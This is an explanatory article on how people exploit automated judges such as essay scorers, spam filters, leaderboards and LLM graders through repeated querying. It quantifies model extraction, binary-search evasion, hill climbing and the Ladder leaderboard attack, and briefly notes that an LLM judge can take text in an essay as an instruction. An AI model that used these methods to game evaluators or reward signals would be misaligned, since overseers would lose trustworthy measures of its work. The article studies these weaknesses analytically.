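# How people learn to exploit automated judges through repeated querying

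## What does it mean to exploit an automated judge?

An automated judge is software that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects people's work. Schools use automated judges to mark essays, employers to sift applications, and search engines to rank web pages. Many organisations now also use a large language model to grade or compare texts, which is known as an LLM judge. Most of these systems give the people they judge some response, even if only a rejection, and many let them try again. A query is a submission that gets a response. Over several queries, a person can learn which changes affect the score, including some that don't improve the work. Exploiting a judge, or gaming it, means using those changes to raise the score.

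In 2008 a school district in Santa Clarita, California, gave its fourth-graders a program called MY Access!, which assessed their drafts before a teacher saw them. A student could put in longer words, resubmit the draft and get a higher score. Jim Klein, the district's director of information services, said in T.H.E. Journal's *The Surprising Truth About Writing Auto-Graders* (2013), "Use well-constructed sentences and million-dollar words and your score goes up." Only the part about well-constructed sentences is ordinary good advice.

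Repeated querying does not always raise the score. *In Defense of Utah Write* (2013), written by an English teacher, describes a student, "Bob", who submitted an essay to a scoring program 15 times in under an hour and a half, often after fixing one misspelling or changing the spacing. Nine days later Bob submitted seven more drafts in 22 minutes, mostly with bigger words from a thesaurus. The score hardly moved. The teacher was answering a complaint from Bob's mother, so the account is not neutral, but the submission times came from the program's log.

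### Constructs and proxies

The terms for this problem date from the first essay-scoring program, which Ellis Page built in the 1960s. Page called a quality that readers care about, such as apt word choice, a "trin", for intrinsic variable. He called a feature that a computer can count a "prox", for approximation. One example is the share of words in an essay that do not appear on a list of common ones. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) uses the more common terms "construct" and "proxy" instead.

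Page's 1966 paper reported on a program that scored 276 high-school essays from 32 features. Its scores correlated at 0.65 with the average human mark, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Page also raised an objection: "Won't this grading system be easy to con?" A shrewd student might simply put in the features that the program used as proxies for good writing. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani return to the question in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (2020) and answer that students certainly can and do con such systems. Both work for Educational Testing Service, which makes one of the main scoring engines, so their concession carries some weight. In the 2003 handbook *Automated Essay Scoring*, Chung and Baker treat this as a validity problem, because a test fails to measure writing if people can get high scores by figuring out the algorithm.

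### How the score comes about

A feature-based scorer starts from essays that people have already graded. The developers count features in each essay, then use regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce the human grades. A new essay's score is the weighted sum

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a feature and each w its weight. The follow-up to Page's 1966 paper prints the whole list. Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, used 30 features and 272 essays, each with grades from at least four teachers. Essay length had a weight of .32, variation in word length .30, average word length .12 and spelling errors −.13. With everything else equal, then, an essay one standard deviation longer than average gained about a third of a standard deviation in its predicted grade, whatever the extra words meant.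 On a fresh set of essays the program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another.

Such a scorer has blind spots, which are changes to an essay that move the score without a matching change in the construct. Its weights reflect correlations in essays by students who had no reason to write for a computer. The better writers in that sample used longer words, so a student can raise the score by using longer words without writing any better. Perelman compares this to a visitor who sees a wall of books and concludes that the owner is well read. That is usually a fair guess, but anyone can buy books by the shelf-foot. Page acknowledged that the program also largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within a sentence leaves its length and vocabulary unchanged.

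In a later chapter of the same 2003 handbook, Page argued that coaching a writer on all 30 to 40 variables in a typical model at once would be hard, and that anyone who mastered them all would probably be a good writer. Perelman disagreed in KSUT's *Computers Grade Essays Fast But Not Always Well* (2012), saying that any student who can read can learn to score very highly. Page's early weights support Perelman's view. Two features had weights of .30 or more and no other exceeded .14, so a student had little need to master thirty. Later engines measured richer features, but Perelman and three undergraduates still got top marks from one of them with computer-generated nonsense.

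An LLM judge works from a prompt rather than such a list of weights. The prompt contains instructions, the work itself and usually a rubric, and the model generates a grade as it would any other text. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with AI help, gave a small OpenAI model the official rubric for an American college-level essay exam and asked for a whole-number score on each of three criteria, six points in all, with a brief justification for each. One of the researchers then reviewed and finalised the grades. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) uses a prompt that casts the model as a rater of essays by English learners and reserves five points for "native-like facility", without defining the phrase. The model interprets it using associations from its training, which can include features that merely tend to accompany good writing, such as length or an assured tone. The essay and the instructions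 also reach the model as one stream of text, so a sentence in the essay can act as an instruction to the grader. People find these weaknesses by trial and error, since there is no list of weights to consult.

Both designs are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a poorer guide to what it used to track once people have a reason to raise it.

### What comes back

How fast anyone can find a blind spot depends on the feedback. The table runs from the least revealing form to the most.

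| Feedback | Example | What a person learns from changing one thing |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A hiring filter rejects an application | Whether the change crossed the cut-off; usually nothing |
| Rank | A web page moves from ninth place to seventh | That the change may have helped, unless competitors slipped |
| Score | An essay gets a 4 out of 6 | Whether the change helped, and roughly how much |
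| Scores by criterion | An essay gets separate marks for organisation and sentence structure | Which part of the rule the change touched |
| Written reasons | An LLM judge explains each mark | What to try next |

The order is rough, since a rank among a thousand competitors can register a smaller change than a score on a six-point scale can. Many products also return several forms of feedback at once. For example, Utah Compose, a writing-practice program, answers each draft immediately with an overall score, an evaluation of separate characteristics such as style and organisation, and spelling and grammar comments in the text. Written reasons may not be the real cause of a score, even though they seem to reveal the most. The prompt in *Authorship Drift* puts the three scores first and the comments last, so the comments may justify scores the model has already produced.

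Some feedback is unintended, such as how quickly a grade arrives. When 12-year-old Lazare Simmons submitted a history assignment on the online platform Edgenuity in 2020, a mark of 50% came back in less than a second. Simmons's mother realised from the speed that no teacher had read the answers, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*.

The query budget, which is the number of submissions a person can make before the result counts, also matters. Bob's teacher allowed 50 submissions, while many job applicants get one.

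### Better work, luck and gaming

A score can rise because the work has improved. Bob's teacher reports that classmates who restructured their essays or added evidence got significantly higher scores, and that most students learned with practice to earn an A on the first submission.

Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) describes how Lazare Simmons began to answer each short question with two long sentences followed by a string of loose keywords. For a question about Constantinople's location, the keywords included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India". He then got perfect scores. This is gaming, but not a pure case, because he usually took the keywords from the assigned article or video, which requires at least some attention to the material.

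Luck can also raise a score, and its effect is easier to overlook. An LLM judge can give the same text different marks on different runs. A fixed formula always gives the same text the same mark, but a writer's work still varies between attempts. Page measured 30 features in two essays by the same students, written about a month apart, and the lengths of the two essays correlated at only .55. A second attempt may therefore score higher on the measured features even if the writer's skill hasn't changed. Anyone who submits many times and keeps the best result benefits from this variation. If chance shifts each score independently, and the shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five tries will average about 0.6 points above the writer's true level, and the best of fifty about 1.1.

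### The judge gap

To tell these causes apart, someone has to measure the work a second time, by other means. A held-out judge is an assessor, human or machine, whose scores the person being judged never sees and so cannot practise against. The judge gap compares the two:

judge gap = (rise in the judge's score) − (rise in quality according to independent assessors, on the same scale).

Suppose an LLM judge scores four students' drafts on a six-point scale, and each student goes from a 3 on the first draft to a 5 on the last. A panel of teachers then grades every first and last draft without knowing which is which, and the researchers rerun the judge several times on each last draft.

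| What the student did | Judge, first to last | Judge on rerun (average) | Panel, first to last | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the argument | 3 → 5 | 5 | 3 → 5 | 0 |
| Swapped in long words | 3 → 5 | 5 | 3 → 3 | 2 |
| Did some of each | 3 → 5 | 5 | 3 → 4 | 1 |
| Resubmitted one draft and kept the best score | 3 → 5 | 3 | 3 → 3 | 2, or 0 on rerun |

The four students look identical if we see only the judge's scores. The panel can tell when long words raised a score, and a rerun shows when luck did. But a fixed formula returns the same number every time, so rerunning it can't distinguish an accidental hit on a blind spot from a deliberate one.

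West Virginia has run something close to a held-out judge. T.H.E. Journal reports that 50 to 60 teachers regraded student papers by hand each year without seeing the marks from the state's scoring program. Sandy Foster, who coordinated the work, said that in most cases the program agreed with a teacher more closely than two teachers agreed with each other. But she also said that some students wrote one good paragraph and pasted it in several times, and that the program did not always detect this. If only a few students use the trick, agreement across all papers stays high even if those few gain a great deal. Chung and Baker call agreement with human graders necessary but insufficient. Measuring a judge gap requires the first and last drafts of people who have had the chance to learn how the scorer works.

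It also needs enough good assessors. Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, gives the usual correlation between two human essay graders as 0.50 or 0.60. At 0.50, the average of four graders has a reliability of 0.8, which is enough to compare groups of students but leaves a one-point gap for a single student open to doubt. Viadero also notes that human graders tend to give longer essays higher scores. A student who pads an essay may therefore fool the panel as well as the machine, which would make the measured gap too small.

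Readers also disagree about what they are looking for. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which 53 readers, including lawyers, scientists, editors and business executives, sorted student essays by merit without being given a definition of it. The readers fell into five groups, which prioritised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Whether a revision closes or opens a gap between an essay's automated score and its merit could therefore depend on which group judges the merit.

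Transitions show how awkward this can get. Suppose a rubric asks for them, and a student goes back through a draft adding "however" and "therefore". If those words mark turns that the argument really takes, a reader will follow it more easily, and the essay is better. Perelman cites an account from 1983 of the other possibility: graders at Brooklyn College found a whole batch of placement essays that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A program that counts connectives would credit both. (Page's early program would have credited neither. Connectives went with higher grades there, at a correlation of .18, but their weight once the other features were in the sum was −.02.)

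The judge gap classifies such cases by effect, regardless of the student's motive. If the panel's score rises as much as the machine's, the student has improved the essay, even if a higher score was the only aim. But if the panel uses the same rubric and gives a point for transitions wherever they appear, the gap is zero for the Brooklyn essays as well. The dispute is then about the rubric, and whether transitions are part of good writing or only a common sign of it.

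## How much does each score reveal about the rule behind it?

For a simple judge, we can calculate how many queries it takes to work out the rule. The easiest case is a weighted sum like the one in Page's program, returned without rounding. In shorthand, the rule is

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the weighted sum of d features, with x for the features and w for their weights, and b is a constant. Someone who knows which features count, but not how much, has d + 1 unknown numbers to find. Each exact score supplies one equation, so d + 1 suitable scores are enough to recover the whole rule.

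### Exact scores

Suppose an essay scorer uses three features: length in hundreds of words, average word length in letters, and number of spelling errors. A student submits a draft and then three variants, each with one change.

| Submission | Length | Average word | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 400 words | 4.5 letters | 5 | 3.1 |
| With 100 more words | 500 words | 4.5 letters | 5 | 3.6 |
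| With longer words | 400 words | 5.0 letters | 5 | 3.4 |
| With errors corrected | 400 words | 4.5 letters | 0 | 4.1 |

The extra hundred words added 0.5, so the weight on length is 0.5 per hundred words. Raising the average word length by half a letter added 0.3, so the weight on word length is 0.6 per letter. Correcting five errors added 1.0, so each error lowers the score by 0.2. For the first draft, these weights give 0.5 × 4 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.7. Its score was 3.1, so b is −0.6. The student can now calculate an essay's score before writing it. An essay of 700 words with an average of 5.0 letters per word and no errors will get 5.9, regardless of the quality of its argument.

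The variants have to differ in independent ways, though each can change several features at once. A student who always adds words and errors in the same proportion can't separate their effects. Three submissions would not be enough, because infinitely many rules fit three equations in four unknowns.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method to copy commercial-style prediction models. Their simplest targets were logistic regressions, which pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Undoing the curve turns each probability into a linear equation. The attack recovered every one of these models from d + 1 answers, an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than ten cents. More complicated models needed more queries. A small neural network with 2,225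 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries before the copy agreed with it on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that such attacks take one to four queries per parameter and that the attacker must know the model's type. The inputs can be meaningless, since they only serve to set up equations. A program can submit such inputs more easily than a student whose teacher may look at the drafts.

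### Whole points and verdicts

Many essay scorers return only whole points. Rounding changes the four scores in the table to 3, 4, 3 and 4. Longer words then seem to have no effect on the score, and adding a hundred words seems to raise it as much as correcting all five errors.

The student can recover the lost precision by finding the length at which the score changes. The first draft gets a 3 at 400 words, and a 600-word version would get a 4. A binary search repeatedly tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the change. A 500-word version gets a 4, but versions of 450 and 475 words get a 3, so the change lies between 475 and 500. Eight steps narrow the 200-word range to less than one word and show that the score changes at 480. The student can then measure other features against length. Correcting one spelling error lowers that length from 480 words to 440, so one error cancels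 the benefit of 40 words.

The same search works on a judge that only accepts or rejects. Lowd and Meek (2005) described it for spam filters in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The attacker then searches along each feature in turn for the value at which the verdict flips again. The number of queries per feature grows with the logarithm of the precision, so one more decimal place takes only three or four more queries. Verdicts can't reveal the scale of the weights, because doubling all the weights and the cut-off would leave every decision the same, but the ratios between weights are enough to decide what to change.

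No search method can get more than one bit of information from a yes-or-no answer, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules. If a rule has three weights and each can take any of 100 values, there are a million possible rules, and it takes at least 20 verdicts to guarantee finding the right one. With a six-point score, the minimum is eight. People rarely get near these minimums, because a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. A job applicant who expects rejection 95% of the time learns an average of 0.29 bits from each verdict.

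Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when the score is hidden. When their logistic regressions returned only a verdict, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the score was visible. A method that concentrated its queries near the suspected cut-off needed 827 to produce a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. Amazon's service took a tenth of a second per query, so a program could send 2,050 queries in under four minutes, but an applicant limited to five submissions could not.

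### Noise

So far the same work has always received the same score. If repeated scores of one text vary with a standard deviation of σ, a student who wants to know whether one version beats another has to average several scores of each. With m scores per version, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/m). For a true difference of Δ to equal two standard errors, the student needs

m = 8σ²/Δ².

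With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the formula gives 50 scores of each version, or 100 queries to test one change. Even then, the measured difference would reach two standard errors only half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes about 100 scores of each version. By the same formula, a trick worth a full point needs only two scores of each version, so noise hides a judge's small weights much better than its worst blind spots.

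Noise also creates false discoveries. With the same σ, the highest score among 20 equally good versions will average 0.93 points above their true level by luck alone. If the version with that score happens to open with a quotation, the student may conclude that quotations raise the score. Resubmitting that version a few times would correct the mistake, but it would use up queries.

### Raising the score without knowing the rule

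Most people who want a higher score don't need to know the rule's weights. They can make a change, keep it if the score rises and undo it if the score falls, which is known as hill climbing. Lowd and Meek built their analysis around this distinction between learning a rule and getting a better result from it. Their attacker wants a message that gets through the filter with as few unwanted changes as possible, and learns only as much about the filter as that requires.

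One of their results shows that evading a filter can be much easier than learning its rule. When every feature is either on or off, such as whether an email contains a certain word, finding out whether a given feature matters at all can be computationally intractable. Yet with a manageable number of queries, an attacker can find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from any accepted message and repeatedly tries to undo one of the changes, or to replace two of them with one, for as long as the filter still accepts the result.

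Hill climbing also works surprisingly well when scores are noisy. For example, a writer might face a judge with noise of σ = 0.5 and have many possible edits, half of which would raise the true score by 0.2 and half of which would lower it by 0.2. The writer scores the current draft and the edited draft once each and keeps the higher-scoring one. This picks the better version only 61% of the time, but 100 queries allow 50 such comparisons, for an expected total gain of about 1.1 points. A writer who instead uses all 100 queries to test a single edit will almost certainly judge it correctly, but the expected gain is only about 0.1. The first writer can expect a higher score but learns very little about which edits helped.

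This calculation assumes that the effects of edits add up and that the writer rescores the current draft each time. A writer who instead compares each new draft with the best score so far can get stuck, because one lucky score can be higher than the scores of drafts that are actually better. Rounding causes a different problem. If no single edit is worth enough to change a whole-point score, the writer can't tell which edits help. This may have happened during Bob's long run of small edits in Utah, although many of them probably had no effect. Where features interact, a writer can also reach a draft that no single edit improves, even though a complete rewrite would score higher.

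### Where the effort goes

A person who does know the weights still has to decide what to change, and some changes are harder than others. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, use a standard model of this choice. A person whose features would naturally be x₀ picks new features x to maximise the score minus the cost of the change:

w·x + b − ½(x − x₀)ᵀC(x − x₀).

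The matrix C describes how hard each feature is to move. The cost is quadratic, which means that each further step in the same direction is harder than the last. At the best choice, a little more change would add as much cost as it adds to the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives w − C(x − x₀) = 0, and therefore

x* = x₀ + C⁻¹w.

This is the person's best response to the rule. If changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing another, the person changes each feature by its weight divided by its cost. The next table applies this to the essay scorer, using invented costs.

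| Feature | Weight | Cost | Best change | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (hundreds of words) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 200 more words | 1.0 |
| Average word length (letters) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 letters longer | 0.3 |
| Spelling errors | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2 fewer | 0.4 |

Word length has the largest weight per unit but adds the fewest points because it is hard to change. The score rises by 1.7 points in total, but for the student, the effort offsets half of that gain. The formula doesn't distinguish better work from gaming. The best response includes correcting two errors, which improves the essay, and adding 200 words of padding, which doesn't. Björkegren and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the change improves the quality being measured, such as a student who "games" a test by studying.

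The off-diagonal entries of C cover changes that make each other easier or harder. A longer essay, for example, leaves more text to check for errors. Björkegren and colleagues also let people differ in how easily they can game a rule. If everyone could game it equally easily, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same, though the effort would be wasted. The ranking becomes unreliable when some people find gaming much easier than others. In a simulation chosen to show how bad this can get, a rule relied heavily on one easily changed behaviour, and some people could game it ten times as easily as others. The rule's average squared error rose from 0.27 to nearly 4,000 once people responded to it.

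In a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, the same researchers measured how hard it is to change particular phone habits by paying participants to change them and tracking the results with an app. Participants could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than incoming ones, and the average length of their calls more easily than how much the length varied. A designer could use such estimates to predict which features people will target first.

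The best way to get past a cut-off also depends on how the cost of a change grows with its size. Lowd and Meek assume that each additional unit of change to a feature adds the same cost. In that case, the lowest-cost approach is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If the cost grows with the square of the change, the lowest-cost approach spreads the change over many features. In both cases, someone with wrong estimates of the weights will waste effort on the wrong changes.

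### Combining lucky guesses

In machine-learning contests, queries can produce a high score without any understanding of the task. Entrants in contests on the platform Kaggle submit predictions for a set of cases whose correct labels are hidden. A public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on some of those labels, and the rest decide the final ranking. Suppose there are 4,000 public labels, each a yes or a no, and the score is the share that an entrant gets right. That share is a linear function of the hidden labels, so 4,000 suitable exact scores would reveal the entire answer key. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets part of the way with far fewer:

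1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Note the score of each list. All of them will be close to 50%, with chance deviations of slightly under one percentage point.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each label, take a majority vote among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

The remaining lists score about 50.6% on average, so each guess in them is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The vote combines these weak hints about each label. As the number of lists grows, the total of the hints grows in proportion, while the random variation in the vote grows only with the square root of that number. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a probability of at least two thirds, the final list beats 50% by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of public labels. By a rough calculation, the constant is about 0.22. With 4,000 labels,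 250 queries would then bring the score to about 56%. Doubling the gain takes four times as many queries, so 1,000 queries would bring the score to about 61%.

None of the gain in the public score carries over to other labels. Blum and Hardt's simulation had another 8,000 labels that the public score did not use, and the final list did no better than a coin toss on them. These labels act as a held-out judge, so the judge gap is the entire gain.

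Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack, which still works if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels that is 1.6 percentage points, so the attack would work even if scores were rounded to whole percentages. Adding random noise can help more. In tests reported in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or 4.7 points for 4,000 labels, mostly neutralised the attack.

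Ordinary contestants may never do anything like this. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little sign that the public scores were inflated. If anything, the leading entries did slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones. The teams averaged nine submissions, and on yes-or-no labels even the deliberate attack would gain only about one percentage point from nine queries. Blum and Hardt suggest that inflation may also be low because entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder, the researchers' own defence, which releases a new score only after a clear improvement.

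### Why LLM judges fit the model badly

An LLM judge has no fixed list of features, so there is no d to count. The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the text, so an example that strengthens one essay may be a digression in another. A writer also can't easily change one thing at a time, since using longer words may also alter a sentence's tone and clarity. Tramèr and colleagues worked out undocumented details of Amazon's models by testing each likely option, but a language model has far too many possible rules for that. Hill climbing doesn't require a list of possible rules, and it works on any judge that returns a usable score.

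The amount of noise varies widely between judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Repeated scores of the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, equivalent to roughly 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6. With that much noise, testing a change worth 0.2 points would take nine or ten scores of each version instead of 50. Much of the noise came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and all of the variance, depending on the model.

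Studies disagree about how consistently models judge chatbot answers, even when the models are closely related. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge, a Qwen 3 model, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the cases in the benchmark MT-Bench. Its self-agreement score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B on the same benchmark, using the same statistic. Anyone who wants to know how noisy a judge is has to measure that judge with its own prompt and settings.

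A consistent judge is also easier to exploit, because each query reveals more. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency of the 14 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. But on JudgeBench, another benchmark, it changed its verdict in 37% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Someone who could control the order would need very few queries to notice this. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was almost equally consistent on that benchmark, the figure was 2%. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove this kind of error, and it gives someone searching for a blind spot a clearer signal. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a judge's marks more stable but no closer to human marks.

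What a person has learned can also go out of date. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the scores of the same essays fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. A student who revised an essay across such an update could see the score drop and undo a good revision. But many LLM judges run on models that anyone can use, so a person who guesses the prompt can practise on a private copy, limited only by the cost of running it. The copy may still be misleading if the guess is poor. Sunkavalli's ranking of the judges from harsh to lenient changed considerably with a reworded English rubric.

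Feedback from an LLM judge often includes a separate mark for each criterion. The judge's overall impression of an essay influences all of these marks, so five marks give less than five times as much information as one. In Sunkavalli's tests on a group of cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the overlap between marks. Separate calls therefore give more useful feedback both to students and to people looking for the judge's blind spots.

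Written reasons can reveal much more than a score alone. A score on a six-point scale carries at most 2.6 bits, while a comment that correctly identifies one of 32 possible faults carries up to five, as much as the answers to five perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. A comment can also point out a problem the writer hadn't considered, such as a missing counterargument, whereas a score only helps to test ideas the writer already has. The writer can check whether the comment gives the real cause of the score by making the suggested change and resubmitting, provided the effect is large enough to distinguish from random variation in the scores.

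## How well do people learn a hidden scoring rule?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments in which people try to learn hidden weights, a task known as multiple-cue probability learning. A participant sees several cues, such as the size of a circle and the position of a pointer on its edge, and predicts a number that depends on them. In the standard version, the experimenter reveals the correct number after each prediction. The number is often a weighted sum of the cues plus random error, so the task resembles working out an essay scorer's rule from a pile of scored essays. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) lists 315 references on the subject.

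### Learning weights from examples

People can learn which cues matter most within a few dozen trials. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The best weights were .50, .33 and .17, and the participants' predictions reflected average weights of about .41, .33 and .21. The averages were in the right order and clearly separate after 40 trials, although some individuals may have had the order wrong. The predictions correlated at about .73 with the correct answers, compared with .83 for perfect use of the cues. Smedslund, who ran the first experiment with several cues in 1955, found that people learned slowly and inefficiently and differed widely from one another.

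Replacing an old rule takes longer than learning a first one. The same three researchers gave 29 nurses 100 trials in which the cues had weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the nurses ranked the cues correctly within 20 trials. The researchers then reversed the weights without a pause, and the nurses did not rank them correctly again until the third block of 20 trials. Hoffmann, Helversen and Rieskamp (2017) saw a similar pattern with four cues. Accuracy rose over 200 trials, fell when the weights changed, and then recovered. A student who has worked out one version of an essay scorer may be equally slow to adapt to an update.

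Uhl (1963), also in Holzworth's bibliography, gave 80 students 150 trials each on rules with no random error. They did markedly better when the cues had very unequal weights than when the weights were similar. This suggests that Page's early essay scorer, which had two dominant features, would have been easy to learn. Brehmer (1971) found that people are best at using rules in which the number rises with the cue, worse when it falls as the cue rises, and worst when the relation is curved. A scorer that rewards length up to 600 words and penalises it beyond that should therefore be harder to figure out than one that always rewards length.

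Schoolchildren can also partly learn a hidden scoring rule. Montanelli (1972) tested 144 pupils from grades 3 to 9 on a rule with three cues. Older children generally did better. The pupils used several cues at once, but most of their judgments relied on only two of the three.

### Knowing the rule and applying it

A person may know roughly what counts and still apply that knowledge unevenly. Researchers separate the two problems with the "lens model equation":

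r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)).

Here r is the correlation between a person's predictions and the correct answers. G measures how well the person's weights match the real ones. Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the correct answer, and Rₛ measures the person's consistency, or how closely their predictions follow a weighted sum. C measures any agreement that the two weighted sums don't account for.

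When the scorer is an exact weighted sum of visible features, Rₑ is 1, so the square root is zero and the equation reduces to r = G·Rₛ. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task settings. In settings where people had a chance to learn, G averaged .85, Rₛ averaged .82, and their product averaged .71. Neither G nor Rₛ depended much on how predictable the task was, so .71 is a reasonable guess at how well people would predict a fixed formula's scores after some practice. A correlation of .71 accounts for half the variation in scores. Wrong weights and inconsistent use of them contribute about equally to the shortfall.

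G was also higher with fewer cues, averaging .88 across all the settings with two or three cues and .71 with more. Commercial essay scorers use many more than three.

Karelaia and Hogarth report figures from both the start and the end of learning for 163 settings. Over an average of 103 trials, the correlation between people's predictions and the correct answers rose by .18, or 44%, which implies a rise from about .41 to .59. People did learn, but 103 trials is twice the number of submissions that Bob's teacher in Utah allowed.

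### Being told the weights

Information about the rule helps people learn it more than a series of correct answers does. In an experiment by Todd and Hammond (1965), which Holzworth describes, 72 students used three cues on the front of each card to estimate a number on the back. One group saw the correct number after every estimate. Another was told how much they had relied on each cue and how much each cue was worth. The second group did better than the first, and a third group that received both kinds of feedback did no better than the second.

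In *Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue*, 96 people sorted human-like figures into categories using four facial features. People who were told only "right" or "wrong" learned significantly less about the rule behind the categories than those who received information about the cues or the rule itself.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about the task was the only type of feedback that reliably helped across studies. They found no evidence that revealing the correct answer after each trial improved learning. A score is that kind of feedback, so this seems to suggest that resubmitting drafts would not help a writer learn the rule. But they compared studies that differed in many other ways, and the nurses could hardly have noticed the reversed weights without seeing the answers. Also, in most of these experiments, all the cues change together from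 one trial to the next. A writer can change one thing in a draft and compare the scores, which makes each score much more informative.

Even people who know the weights may not use them properly. Miller (1971) asked clinicians, statisticians and students to predict exam results from three cues and told everyone how strongly each cue correlated with the results. One cue, an essay mark, had a correlation of −0.32, so higher essay marks tended to go with lower exam results. According to Holzworth's summary, predictions were worse when a cue's label clashed with its correlation, except among the statisticians. People seem to find it hard to apply a rule that contradicts their expectations.

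### Choosing what to test

Most of these experiments name the cues in advance and give participants no say in what they see. Klayman (1988), in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, studied a situation closer to querying a judge. In two studies, 36 students learned to predict a computer display whose behaviour depended on four to six cues, several of which they hadn't been told about. The students discovered hidden cues from the feedback, and did so more effectively when they could design their own tests. Klayman suggests that random error makes discovery harder than hidden causes alone do, but the students still found hidden cues, so a noisy LLM judge may slow people down without stopping them.

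People can also learn more than they can explain. In a 1972 experiment by van Bolhuis-Bouma and Oostlander, 23 students moved towards the best use of three weighted cues but described what they were doing only in very general terms. Holzworth, summarizing the study, describes their judgments as automatic and hard to put into words. Researchers who interview students or job applicants could therefore underestimate how much those people have learned about an automated judge.

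### Paying people to look like high earners

Participants in these laboratory tasks tried to predict the right answer and gained nothing by changing the cues, whereas the Kenyan field experiment from the previous section paid people to change them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) modelled their app on those of digital lenders, which use phone data to decide who gets a loan. Smartphone owners in Nairobi could accept a challenge each week, and the researchers paid their earnings through mobile money at the end of the week.

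In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment for uploading their data. Simple challenges paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final weeks, complex challenges paid according to what the app predicted about the person. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone intelligent, married or skilled with technology.

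The researchers randomly varied how much participants knew about the rule. Under an opaque rule, participants saw only the target and the maximum reward. Under a transparent rule, they also saw the payment formula in plain language and sliders that calculated the earnings from any number of calls and texts. The table shows the ordinary rule for income and the average change in behaviour compared with control weeks.

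| Behaviour | Payment per action | Change, opaque | Change, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 cents | −4.7 | +13.7 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 cents | +12.5 | −17.5 |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 cents | +17.4 | −6.5 |

People who didn't know the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, although the rule rewarded the opposite. Based on these averages, their changes cost them about 7 cents a week, while people who knew the rule gained about 15 cents. None of the changes in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the results for all the complex challenges together follow the same pattern. When the rules were opaque, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, which is worse than guessing, compared with 75.4% when the rules were transparent. Participants' ideas about how a high earner or an intelligent person uses a phone were apparently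 a poor guide to the weights.

The rewards were also smaller than they sounded. The income formula started at about 301 shillings, so someone relying on calls alone would have needed over 1,100 calls in a week to earn the full 1,000 shillings. A loan applicant or a student facing an important exam may have a much stronger reason to change their behavior.

The experiment tests disclosure more than repeated querying. Participants saw one payment at the end of a week, after hundreds of calls and texts, and usually faced a different challenge the next week. To limit learning between weeks, the researchers never gave anyone an opaque challenge after a transparent one for the same target (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). The poor results under opaque rules therefore provide little evidence about what a persistent person could learn from many scores.

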